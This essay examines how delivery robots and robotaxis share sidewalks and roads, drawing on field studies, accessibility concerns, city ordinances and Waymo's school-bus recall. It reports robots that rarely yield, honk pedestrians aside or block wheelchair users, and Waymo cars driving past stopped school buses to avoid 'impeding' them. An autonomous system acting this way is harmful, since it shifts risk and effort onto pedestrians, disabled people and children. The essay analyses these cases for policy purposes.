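A shared space offers *fair access* if everyone entitled to use it can get through safely and without unreasonable effort, and if nobody has to keep making room for others who could more easily move aside. Whether access stays fair when robots use the space depends on how much room they take, who adjusts to whom, and who benefits. A robot as narrow as a suitcase takes little room, but if it never changes course, everyone it meets has to go around it. A wider robot that pulls into a driveway whenever someone approaches may be less of a burden. Either robot could be carrying groceries to a man who can't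 leave his home or lunch to someone who could have walked to get it, and people on the sidewalk might reasonably put up with more for the groceries.

Suppose a robot makes 20 deliveries a day and passes 500 people, each of whom loses two seconds by stepping aside. It hits nobody, so its safety record is perfect, but it delays people by a total of almost 17 minutes, or 50 seconds per delivery. People also delay each other this way all day, but they step aside for each other, and a robot that always keeps going never does.

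### Near misses on a campus

The most detailed counts come from Northern Arizona University, where Starship's robots deliver meals along paths that students also use. *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (Gehrke, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 187 hours of video from cameras placed at ten sites for five days in 2021. For each encounter, the study measured the time between one party leaving the spot where the two paths met and the other reaching it. It classed gaps of up to 1.5 seconds as dangerous conflicts, up to 3 seconds as moderate conflicts, and up to 5 seconds as normal. It excluded encounters that people had started on purpose. Of the remaining 192 encounters with pedestrians or cyclists, 40 were dangerous and 66 were moderate.

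That is about one dangerous conflict for every five hours of video, but "dangerous" refers only to timing. Gehrke and colleagues concede that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and they took them partly from research on cars turning across the path of cyclists. A gap of 1.5 seconds is alarming when a car is involved but fairly ordinary between people on a busy path. In twelve encounters the gap was zero, so either the person and the robot collided or part of the person's body was above the robot, as when someone steps over it.

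The study also recorded what the pedestrians did.

| | Robot arrived first | Pedestrian arrived first |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian swerved | 51 | 54 |
| Pedestrian stopped, slowed or sped up | 6 | 2 |
| Pedestrian did nothing | 38 | 18 |
| **Total** | **95** | **74** |

Pedestrians took evasive action in 113 of the 169 encounters. They did so more often when they had arrived first (76%) than when the robot had (60%).

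The robots also took evasive action, mostly by stopping or slowing down. The published totals imply that they did so in roughly 60% of encounters. But when a robot stops in someone's path, that person still has to go around it. The study has no comparable figures for pedestrians meeting each other, so it can't show how much more people swerve for robots than for each other.

In the campus data, the robot reached the meeting point first in 57% of encounters. The Canadian magazine Policy Options later wrote that the robots were to blame in most cases, but arriving first does not put a robot at fault.

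The amount of free space seems to have mattered a great deal. At one site, the path was 19 feet wide and no other path crossed it. More than 200 pedestrians passed every 15 minutes on average, yet the researchers recorded no encounters. Another site had a path about half as wide and far fewer pedestrians, but they recorded 29 encounters with pedestrians there. The narrow site also had almost three times as many robots, so width was not the only difference.

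### Robots that need rescuing

In 2021 the robot company Kiwibot took part in trials in Pittsburgh, San José, Detroit and Miami-Dade County. *Piloting sidewalk Delivery Robots in Pittsburgh, Miami-Dade County, Detroit, and San Jose* (Howell, Steckler and Larco, 2022) covers all four. According to *Pilot results* (Carey, 2022), the robots completed 3,000 trips with no reported pedestrian safety incidents. Participants also reported no significant conflicts with pedestrians. In Streetsblog SF's *‘Pedestrian Delivery Robots’ Have a Lot of the Same Challenges As … Pedestrians*, Larco suggested this was because each place had fewer than ten robots and some of their usual routes had very few people on them.

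Observers in two of these cities saw many problems that a count of safety incidents leaves out. For *Robots Among Us* (Alexander, 2022), graduate students watched robots for nine hours in downtown San José and three at a shopping mall. The robots stopped and started seemingly at random. People often walked around them, but the robots went around people far less often. The students saw some close calls but no collisions. In nine hours, the robots got stuck nine times and tipped over three times, and bystanders rescued them every time. One construction worker freed a robot from wires on an active building site, and Alexander worries that people might take similar risks on light rail tracks.

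Twelve rescues in nine hours is one every 45 minutes. Robots have probably improved since then, but fleets have also grown. Even at a twentieth of that rate, 100 robots working eight hours a day would need about 53 rescues a day from people the operator doesn't pay.

Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing the Sidewalk*, observed the Pittsburgh trial and interviewed people who encountered the robots. They also saw passers-by free immobilized robots, as well as robots that obstructed the sidewalk and distracted children and dogs. The robots had a screen that could display "Help" and "Thank You." The paper also describes earlier research in Estonia, where pedestrians freed delivery robots from heavy snow and some people commented online that this was free labor for the delivery companies. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*, which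 analyzes 117 TikTok videos and their comments, suggests that robots could do more to express their limitations and request assistance. That would clear a blocked sidewalk sooner, but it would also make it easier for an operator to keep relying on strangers.

Hardly anyone in Pittsburgh benefited from the inconvenience. No more than three robots operated at once, and residents placed only nine orders during the six-month trial. Kiwibot simulated another 1,400 to create more encounters, so nearly everyone who stepped aside was making way for an empty robot. That is defensible in a trial, which is meant to produce knowledge, but it would be hard to justify in a permanent service. San José's project lead, Sarah Abroff, told Carey that the city had found no obvious use that benefited the community or local businesses.

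More than 90% of the 82 people surveyed in San José reacted positively to delivery robots, and more than 80% felt safe around them. In a separate survey by Gehrke and colleagues, people who had often ordered from the campus robots tended to be more comfortable having to dodge one. This may be because people resent making room less when they get something in return, or because those who like robots order from them more often.

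### Robots that ask people to move

Curiosity may explain some of the goodwill in these early trials. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) therefore studied two districts of Seoul where delivery robots had been running for more than a year. The researchers walked alongside the robots for a week in each district. People consistently gave way, and the robots rarely did. When someone blocked a robot's path, it sounded a car horn or played a polite female voice asking to pass.

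The robots in Seoul honked at people, but not at banners, boxes, dogs or other robots. One practical reason is that a person can move and a banner can't. But the robots used their ability to recognize people to clear them out of the way, when an operator could use the same ability to give people priority.

Cheon and Shin wrote mainly to introduce a research method and give no counts, so "consistently" is a judgment from two weeks of watching. They also found that office workers on their way to lunch tended to see the robots as a nuisance but found them endearing on the way back. A survey at one o'clock might therefore give a more favorable result than a survey at noon.

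Robots can also disrupt people without asking for anything. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, analyzed six hours of video of cleaning robots at a European airport, where the robots move among passengers who are trying to get somewhere else. They describe three difficulties, and a robot could have all of them without ever hitting anyone:

- **Halting.** When a robot stops suddenly, a person nearby may stop as well, unsure whether it is letting her go. Both may then wait, or both may start at once.
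- **Groups.** People who walk a few steps apart may still be together. A robot that sees only separate obstacles may drive between a parent and a child.
- **Places.** The same patch of floor can matter more or less depending on what people do there. A robot that pauses in a doorway causes more trouble than one that pauses beside a wall.

The researchers looked for problems, so their videos can't show how common problems are. But the videos help to interpret the campus figures. The Arizona robots avoided people mainly by stopping or slowing down, and a stop helps a pedestrian only if she can tell what it means and has room to pass. Brown and colleagues use the term *accommodation work* for bystanders' adjustments, such as clearing a space for a robot or adapting to its movements.

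### The people an average leaves out

Most people can step around a stopped robot in a second or two, but someone in a wheelchair may have no way around it. Leaving the sidewalk can mean dropping off a curb or sinking into wet grass. The ten people with motor disabilities interviewed for *The Robot in Our Path* already dealt with inadequate ramps and inconsiderate people. They doubted that robots could accommodate them as well as people on foot, and described how they would have to adapt. Ten interviews can't show how often such conflicts happen, but a serious one had already occurred in Pittsburgh in 2019.

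A woman in a wheelchair crossed a busy intersection but could not get onto the sidewalk because a delivery robot was in the way. Policy Options quotes her as saying she was "sitting in the street as the traffic light turned green". The robot took up less than a square meter of pavement, but it blocked her access completely. The danger came from the robot standing still, so its low speed and caution did not help her.

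Blind pedestrians face other risks. Policy Options mentions that they can trip over robots or have their canes damaged, and that guide dogs can struggle to get around the machines. In *The robots occupying our sidewalks*, Girma describes testing a Starship robot in Mountain View, California, by stopping in front of it with a guide dog. The robot stopped about a foot from the dog's nose, and the dog tensed. Nobody got hurt, so the test was a success by the usual measure, but a guide dog alarmed by a machine may guide less well.

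Operators say they have worked on these problems. Starship's *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026) states that contacting disability organizations is one of the first things the company does in a new place. Serve Robotics says it developed its robots' sounds with input from blind people and that the robots carry raised lettering and braille. The sounds could help someone locate a robot about to cross her path, but the braille is useful only to someone who has already found the robot and can touch it safely.

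An average can hide a problem that affects only a few people. Suppose 1,000 people, ten of them in wheelchairs, pass robots on a street each day, and the city compares two designs.

| | 990 people on foot | 10 people in wheelchairs | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stops where it is | 1 s each | 60 s each | **1.6 s** |
| Robot backs up to a wide spot | 2 s each | 2 s each | 2.0 s |

The first design has the lower average delay but leaves ten people stuck for a minute. As with the three options at the gap, which design looks best depends on the method of adding up the delays.

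Small surveys can miss wheelchair users entirely. If one pedestrian in 100 uses a wheelchair, a random sample of 82 has a 44% chance of including none. Alexander's team also interviewed 39 residents and representatives of community organizations, chosen to cover a range of abilities and resources. Their main safety concern was that robots might block parts of a sidewalk or crosswalk that disabled people need.

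### Does helping make up for the space?

Some researchers want delivery robots to do favors for the people they pass. For *More than just a Tool*, Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) built a virtual city in which robots and human characters warned others about oncoming vehicles and closed roads, picked up dropped trash, and helped with a toddler who had wandered off. Twelve employees of a Honda research institute walked around the city on a treadmill for an average of 40 minutes and then gave interviews.

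Half of the twelve participants were open to robots with a social role. But seven thought that robots should specialize in their practical job or at least put it first, and one asked how effective a delivery robot would be if it kept stopping to help. Eleven found it hard to communicate with the robots. All twelve were between 26 and 35 and worked for a company that develops such technology, so the study is more useful for suggesting questions than for establishing what the public wants. It also didn't measure whether the robots got in anyone's way.

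A robot's help can make up for the space it takes only if it reaches the people who lose that space and is worth more to them than what they lost. Warning a jogger about a car is good, but it doesn't help the woman the robot then forces to reverse. She would probably prefer a robot that got out of her way, even if it picked up no trash. An operator may also advertise the favors, which are visible and charming, without recording the delays.

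Coco's partnership with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people, comes closer to real compensation. Coco's robots can report obstacles such as badly parked scooters to the app, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*. Blind pedestrians bear some of the risk from the robots, and these reports give them something useful in return. Warnings about the robots themselves would make the app even more useful. But information wouldn't make up for a blocked curb ramp, because a person in the street couldn't use it to get out of traffic.

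### From one robot to a dozen

By early September 2026, a video of at least a dozen Coco robots crowded together on a Chicago sidewalk had gone viral. Becca Ostien, who filmed it, told CBS News (*Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral*) that the robots in the middle seemed to be trying to get out while those at the edge stood still. She said nobody "without agile feet" could have got past. Coco apologized and blamed a "sidewalk deployment error" in which several robots leaving their station to start the day changed route at the same time. It said it had cleared the sidewalk within minutes and had since added safeguards.

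Each of these robots might have passed a test by itself. One of the models in Seoul is 55 centimeters wide. On a sidewalk two meters wide, one stopped robot leaves 145 centimeters, which is enough for a wheelchair. Two side by side leave 90 centimeters, which is barely enough. Three leave 35, and a wheelchair user has to turn back. The third robot closes a path that the first two left open, so the harm isn't proportional to the number of robots.

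Robots can also block each other. Camron Bridgford, who worked on the four-city trials, told Next City that while eating outside a Miami restaurant, she saw two delivery robots stuck facing each other until one backed out. A trial with one robot can't produce this problem. The number of pairs that could meet head-on also grows faster than the number of robots, from one pair with two robots to 66 with twelve.

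The causes of the two incidents may need different remedies. The Chicago robots belonged to one company, and their routes changed together, so the fault appeared in many places at once, much as it did when Waymo's cars all requested help during the San Francisco blackout. But the company could also fix it for the whole fleet. When two companies' robots block each other, neither company can fix the problem for both. Any common rule about which robot backs up should also account for the people waiting behind them, since the robot with the shorter way back may have a wheelchair user right behind it.

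Before allowing 100 robots, a city would learn more from testing ten of them on a narrow block, where they have to share space with each other and with wheelchair users, than from 1,000 trips by one robot on quiet streets. Testers could close the street to traffic and stage difficult situations there, so that volunteers in wheelchairs aren't exposed to cars. For instance, they could stop several robots at once near a curb ramp and have the volunteers try to get past.

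### The case for the robots

Santa Monica has had much less trouble. Coco, the only operator there, runs 50 to 100 robots, and Trevor Thomas, who manages the city's program, told Next City that complaints are infrequent. Occasionally, someone reports that a robot treated them "brusquely". This record is stronger evidence than the absence of conflicts in the 2021 trials, because the fleet is much larger and operates as a regular service. If the robots were routinely trapping people, the city would probably have heard about it.

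Complaints still miss many problems. Someone delayed ten seconds by a robot is unlikely to look up where to complain, and someone who has begun avoiding a street because of the robots may have no encounter to report. Thomas's account is good evidence against frequent severe harm in Santa Monica, but weak evidence about who steps aside.

Operators also argue that their robots replace cars, which would benefit pedestrians as well as customers. A small electric machine is an attractive alternative to a car that carries one meal. Several people told Alexander's team that the number of car trips saved depends on what the robots replace, since a robot that replaces a cargo bike saves little or nothing. Suppose robots make 100 deliveries, 60 of which would otherwise have gone by car. If drivers would have carried three orders at a time, the robots save 20 car trips. That could still be worthwhile,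 but it would relieve traffic on the road while crowding the sidewalk.

Home delivery can be especially valuable to people who find it hard to go out, including some disabled people. But robots need good sidewalks, and in Pittsburgh, cracked or missing sidewalks and other obstructions kept them out of much of the Garfield neighborhood. People in San José pointed out that poorer districts are more likely to have bad sidewalks, so the people who would benefit most may not get the service. The researchers behind the four-city trials advised against relying on the robots for essential deliveries yet.

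Robots could help repair those sidewalks by recording the damage. Robot.com, formerly Kiwibot, collected about 35,000 data points on sidewalk conditions in one year and says that Washington, D.C., requires it to share them. But New Jersey's bicycle and pedestrian resource center, NJDOT BPRC, found that delivery trials do not appear to store and share accessibility data, except for a Hoboken project designed to collect it. Cities also seem to have done little with the data they have received. Next City found one exception in Venice, Los Angeles, where Coco identified three places that needed curb ramps and the city built them.

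Those ramps help people in wheelchairs, and Coco had its own reason to ask for them, because its robots couldn't get onto the sidewalk either. Robots and wheelchairs both need ramps and smooth pavement, so serving the operator's interest will often help wheelchair users too. Their interests conflict where there is room for only one of them. Robot.com's co-founder David Rodriguez told Next City that robots should stay off any sidewalk too narrow for them to pass someone in a wheelchair. A robot following this rule would have stayed out of the gap between the tree and the scooter if it could tell in advance how narrow the gap was. But Rodriguez declined to give a minimum width, so nobody outside the company can check whether its robots follow the rule.

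## Permits, fines and recalls

A city could set the minimum sidewalk width that Rodriguez declined to name, and every robot company would have to follow it. An operator that avoids narrow sidewalks by choice may lose those deliveries to its rivals, but if the law keeps all robots off them, its rivals can't make those deliveries either. A law also binds companies that enter the city later, which a contract between today's operators can't do. The officials who write the law also answer to many people who will never order anything from a robot.

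None of this helps much unless someone enforces the law, and how often inspectors catch a firm matters as much as the size of the fine. In the game between the two robot firms, pushing through the gap earned a firm up to $100 more a day than waiting. In 2026, Miami-Dade County in Florida considered fining robot operators $250 for a first offense and $500 for each later one. One $500 fine a week would cost a firm about $71 a day, so it would still do better by pushing. Two fines a week would cost it about $143 a day, so it would do better by waiting.

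### Four instruments

| Instrument | Example | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on numbers and places | At most 30 robots per company, and none on a seafront promenade | The legal power to exclude robots, and a way to count and locate them |
| Behavioral rules | Robots must yield to pedestrians | A clear test of compliance, and someone who observes the encounters |
| Charges | A yearly fee for each robot | A measure of use, and a price close to the cost to other people |
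| Liability after the fact | Damages for a broken ankle | A victim who can identify the operator and prove the harm, and an operator that can pay |

Liability works for rare, serious injuries, but it does nothing for the woman who reverses out of the gap. She loses thirty seconds, worth about 17 cents at $20 an hour, which is too little to sue over. A behavioral rule could protect her, but only if an inspector is there or the operator has to hand over its recordings.

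Limits on the number of robots are easier to check, since an official only has to count. They are also the natural remedy for crowding, as when two stopped robots leave a sidewalk passable but a third blocks it. But they apply equally to robots that give way to pedestrians and robots that don't. A flat charge has the same weakness, though it discourages deliveries that are worth less than the space they take up.

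### Robots with a pedestrian's rights

Toronto's city council banned delivery robots from sidewalks in December 2021, partly out of concern for disabled people. A ban is easy to enforce because any robot on the sidewalk is a violation. But it also rules out robot deliveries to people who can't easily go out, and it keeps the city from learning whether better robots could share its sidewalks.

Several US states give robots the legal standing of pedestrians. Miami-Dade County's *Ordinance relating to the operation of personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2026) restates Florida's law, which gives a robot "all the rights and duties applicable to a pedestrian", except that it must yield to pedestrians and must not unreasonably interfere with them or with traffic. Operators therefore have access to the state's sidewalks by default, and local governments have to justify any restriction.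 The comparison with pedestrians is a little odd, because a single company can put a hundred robots on one street.

The legal duty to yield doesn't seem to have been enough to make delivery robots yield. When Coral Gables, Florida, debated the robots in June 2026, Vice Mayor Rhonda Anderson said that they did not yield to pedestrians or move aside for disabled people, and that they drove down the middle of even the wider sidewalks. The city commission then voted unanimously to limit the robots to about 7 mph, require them always to yield, and bar them from standing still for more than 30 minutes, according to Infobae's *Coral Gables aprueba nuevas reglas para robots de delivery* (2026). Serve Robotics got six months to adapt. But if Anderson was right, the robots were already breaking state law, and repeating the duty to yield in a city law will help only if the city enforces it.

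Florida cities can't ban the robots or dictate how many operate, the Miami Herald reported. They can still restrict where robots go. Miami Beach keeps them off the Beachwalk and the Baywalk, two of its busiest promenades, and requires permits and insurance, according to La Nación's *Permisos de US$100 y seguros*. Miami-Dade's draft gave the county more power than the Herald's account would allow. The county could limit the number of permits in a zone and cap the number of robots per permit, provided that the cap on robots did not effectively prohibit them in any zone. State law allows local rules for "safe operation," so the county could defend a cap on crowding as a safety rule, though an operator could argue that it was a partial ban.

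### What happened in Miami-Dade

The county's draft of July 2026 limited robots to 10 mph on ordinary sidewalks and 6 mph in busy areas. In October, a committee lowered the ordinary limit to 8 mph and extended the time a robot could stand idle from 10 to 30 minutes, according to Infobae's *Miami-Dade busca regular los robots de reparto con límites de velocidad* (2026). Robots would have had to yield to pedestrians at all times, stop fully before every crosswalk, and keep clear of wheelchair ramps and bus stops.

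Some of these rules would have been much easier to enforce than others. The draft required *geofencing*, software that restricts a machine's speed or movements based on its location, so robots could keep to the speed limits automatically. It also required an identification number on the outside of each robot and a code or phone number for reaching the operator, so that someone who found one blocking a ramp could report it. The draft had no similar way to enforce the duty to yield. Operators had to report injuries and property damage within 24 hours, but a robot that forces a wheelchair user to reverse usually causes neither, so a company could have filed every required report without the county learning how often its robots yielded.

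Commissioners were due to vote on 17 November. The sponsor, Micky Steinberg, had promised a review after one year to avoid overregulation, according to WLRN's *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County*. The plan failed because commissioners learned that it would cost more than its fees would raise, which the county code does not allow, Miami Today reported in *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026).

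Two inspectors and a clerk would have cost $251,773 a year, a small sum for a county of that size. Roy Coley, the official who prepared the estimate, warned that permits might bring in little unless the industry grew substantially, and that the county should not rely on fines. He was surely right about fines, because covering the cost would have taken more than 500 of them a year at the top rate, and the county would have issued fewer as the rules took effect.

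A yearly fee for each robot looks more promising. With 100 robots in the county, the fee would have to be about $2,500, or 34 cents a delivery if each robot made 20 deliveries a day. With 1,000 robots, it would be about 3 cents a delivery. Unless some other law limits such fees, the county could probably have covered the program's cost by charging more. Making operators fund their own oversight is fair in principle, but under the county's rule, there is no new oversight when the fees fall short, and people still have to step aside for the robots.

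### Permits that a city can take back

Chicago limits delivery robots by ward, the district that elects a city council member. This puts the decision close to the people who use the sidewalk, but it may suit residents better than visitors. Someone in a wheelchair who crosses a ward boundary may not know that different rules apply.

Glendale's 2026 pilot admits two operators with 30 robots each, under agreements that the city can cancel on notice. If each robot earned its operator $20 a day (an invented figure), cancellation would cost the operator $219,000 a year, far more than a $500 fine. But the city may hesitate to impose such a large penalty over a few blocked ramps, so a smaller one, such as cutting the fleet from 30 to 20, might influence an operator more. Admitting only two companies makes it easy to find out whose robot caused a problem, but it shuts out other companies whose robots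 might behave better.

In the UK, it isn't clear whether delivery robots may use the pavement. The Highway Act 1835 forbids driving carriages on footways, and Parliament has not passed a law that clarifies how this applies to small robots. Operators have worked with local councils instead. That can go well while everyone cooperates, but it leaves companies unsure whether they may operate and pedestrians unsure what they can demand of the robots.

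### Waymo and the school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around one. The car passed close to where students were getting off, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October.

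Atlanta's public schools reported six such cases between May and November. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 after the school year began in August. In one Austin case, the car passed the bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Nobody was hurt in either city.

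The cause was a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's recall filing, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a car could stop correctly for a bus, determine that it might be in the bus's way, and drive on to stop "impeding the other vehicle." Making way for a bus is normally considerate, but here the bus had stopped so that children could cross, and the car put the bus's progress ahead of their safety. Ranking the duty to stay stopped above the duty not to obstruct would have prevented this, provided that the software recognized the situation.

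Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. Three days later, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away while students were boarding or leaving buses, until the company could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. The hours were 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The district told CBS News that Waymo refused. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

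The district was not convinced that Waymo's fix had worked. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported that the district counted at least five violations after the fix, and by 1 December the total had reached 20. Waymo filed a voluntary recall that month. A robotaxi recall of this kind is a software update, and every car already had this one.

A remote worker's error also contributed to at least one of the Austin violations. The car stopped for a bus and sent the worker a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The worker wrongly answered that they were not, and the car drove past. No change to the planner would have corrected that answer. Chen (2026) notes in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, has been looking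 into the violations separately.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 cars. The agency opened it because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

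### How to tell whether a fix worked

NHTSA's reason is alarming but doesn't prove that the update failed. The recall covered software that Waymo first released on 20 August 2025, so the faulty version was on the road for about three months, while almost a year passed between the update and the query. In a hypothetical case with 30 violations in those three months and 40 in the following twelve, most would have come after the update, even though the monthly rate had fallen by two-thirds. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped school buses that the cars met in each period.

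Waymo's reply has a similar gap, because a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, and schools are closed for much of the summer. The reply is still fairly strong evidence of improvement. Austin alone recorded 20 violations in about 15 weeks. At that rate, it would have recorded more than 25 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026. If the district was still watching as closely, something had changed. Both statements could be true if the first update did too little and later ones did more.

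The dates also cast doubt on the original diagnosis, because Atlanta's schools traced their cases back to May 2025, three months before Waymo released the software it later recalled. If those dates are right, the recalled version can't explain the earliest cases, and repairing it might have left another cause in place.

A regulator can learn a lot about an ordinary recall by counting repaired cars, because a part such as a faulty brake hose has either been replaced or not. RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) reported that all 2,895 cars had Waymo's update, so the update was complete by that measure. But a change to a planner alters the scores of many possible movements, and it may work for a school bus straight ahead but fail for one across a median. Checking this requires testing the car in the same situations before and after the change.

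Waymo could do most of this before releasing an update. It could replay the recorded violations in simulation, then test with a real school bus on a closed road, using dummies as children and varying their position, the bus's lights and the traffic. The test should include its remote staff. After the release, it could publish the number of violations and encounters. Waymo also needs these figures, and the same figures for human drivers, to support its claim that it drives better than people. An outside tester would make the results more credible, and so would footage from the school buses, which Waymo doesn't control.

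### Emergency crews, tickets and the British standard

NHTSA also wrote a letter in July 2026 about driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews. A firefighter who finds a robotaxi blocking the road has no driver to ask to move it, so she needs a phone number that someone answers at once or a way to move the car herself. Crews also need to be able to keep a whole fleet out of an area, because another car may arrive a minute after they move the first.

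A California law that took effect the same month covers part of this by requiring companies to maintain an emergency phone line and to clear their cars from an area when officials tell them to. Police normally give traffic tickets to a driver, so the law also lets officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company has to report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues its permits. The notice isn't a fine, so its effect depends on what the department does with it. A record of notices could be more useful than fines, because it shows which mistakes a fleet repeats.

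Waymo has responded to the school-bus complaints partly by citing its record of far fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. How good a response that is depends on the legal standard. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as *careful and competent* human drivers, which is stricter than matching the average of all drivers, including drunk ones. The Act also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic offenses, so a fleet could fall short by breaking the law too often even if it rarely hit anyone.

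The standard will be hard to apply because nobody publishes crash rates for careful and competent drivers. Regulators would have to estimate them, for instance by leaving out crashes that involved alcohol or speeding. The standard is easier to apply to a stopped school bus, because a careful driver in Texas waits until the stop arm folds in.

### Local control or uniform rules

San Diego has called for local control over robotaxis, which in California are regulated mainly by state agencies. The Austin case illustrates the appeal of local control. The school district knew when and where children crossed, and it asked for a restriction of about eight hours on school days, but it couldn't impose one because Texas reserves the regulation of driverless cars to the state. A city with the power to close certain streets at certain hours could have protected the students while Waymo worked on its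 software.

Miami-Dade's draft let each municipality adopt stricter or looser rules than the county's. Sidewalk robots can adapt cheaply to local differences in where and how fast they may go, since a robot with geofencing can change its speed at a boundary more reliably than a person can. This weakens operators' objection that a different set of rules in every city would be unworkable. Requiring different lights, brakes or sounds in neighboring towns would be much more expensive, and robots that signaled differently on each side of a city line would confuse pedestrians.

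Local governments also see only part of a problem. There were six violations in Atlanta and about twenty in Austin, and either group might have looked like a local problem, but NHTSA could consider them together. Because the fleet was driving 2 million miles a week, the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before. It could also press for a remedy in every city at once, whereas an order from Austin would have left the same software running in Atlanta. But without a local television station and two school districts, NHTSA might have heard about the problem much later.

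A sensible division would leave the basic driving software to national regulators and give cities a say over places and times, such as narrow sidewalks, busy promenades and school hours. A county or state should be able to overrule city restrictions that mostly move the burden elsewhere. Otherwise, a rich suburb could close its streets to empty robotaxis and send them through a poorer neighborhood next door.

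### Permission first or penalties later

NHTSA does not approve new vehicle technology in advance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency investigates apparent problems, as it told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). This lets useful vehicles onto the road sooner. If robotaxis do prevent many injuries, each month spent waiting for a permit also leaves some people injured who would otherwise have been spared, though nobody can identify them.

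Relying on fines and recalls makes the people in the road part of the test, including children, who can't consent to it, and a fine can't undo a death. Requiring a permit first makes the operator produce evidence while it still has few cars. Examiners can still miss problems. They might have checked that the car stopped for a school bus but not that it stayed stopped. Testing one car also won't reveal problems that only a large fleet has, like the surge of requests for help during the San Francisco blackout.

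Regulators could grant permission in stages, admitting a small fleet, watching it in the situations that matter most, and letting it grow as the evidence improves. They could also withdraw permission for one kind of driving without stopping the rest. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report, claims that California did this in November 2026 by barring Waymo from freeways after its cars had entered closed work zones. If the report is right, the penalty was proportionate to the fault, since the cars could still carry passengers on city streets.

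Renewable permits seem to suit sidewalk robots better than a long review before deployment. Most of the harm is small and builds up over many encounters, so a city can't observe it in advance, and hardly anybody will sue over it afterwards. Miami-Dade's draft would have issued permits for up to a year and renewed them only if the operator showed that it had complied. This condition could have helped wheelchair users a good deal if the county had also required operators to record how often their robots gave way.
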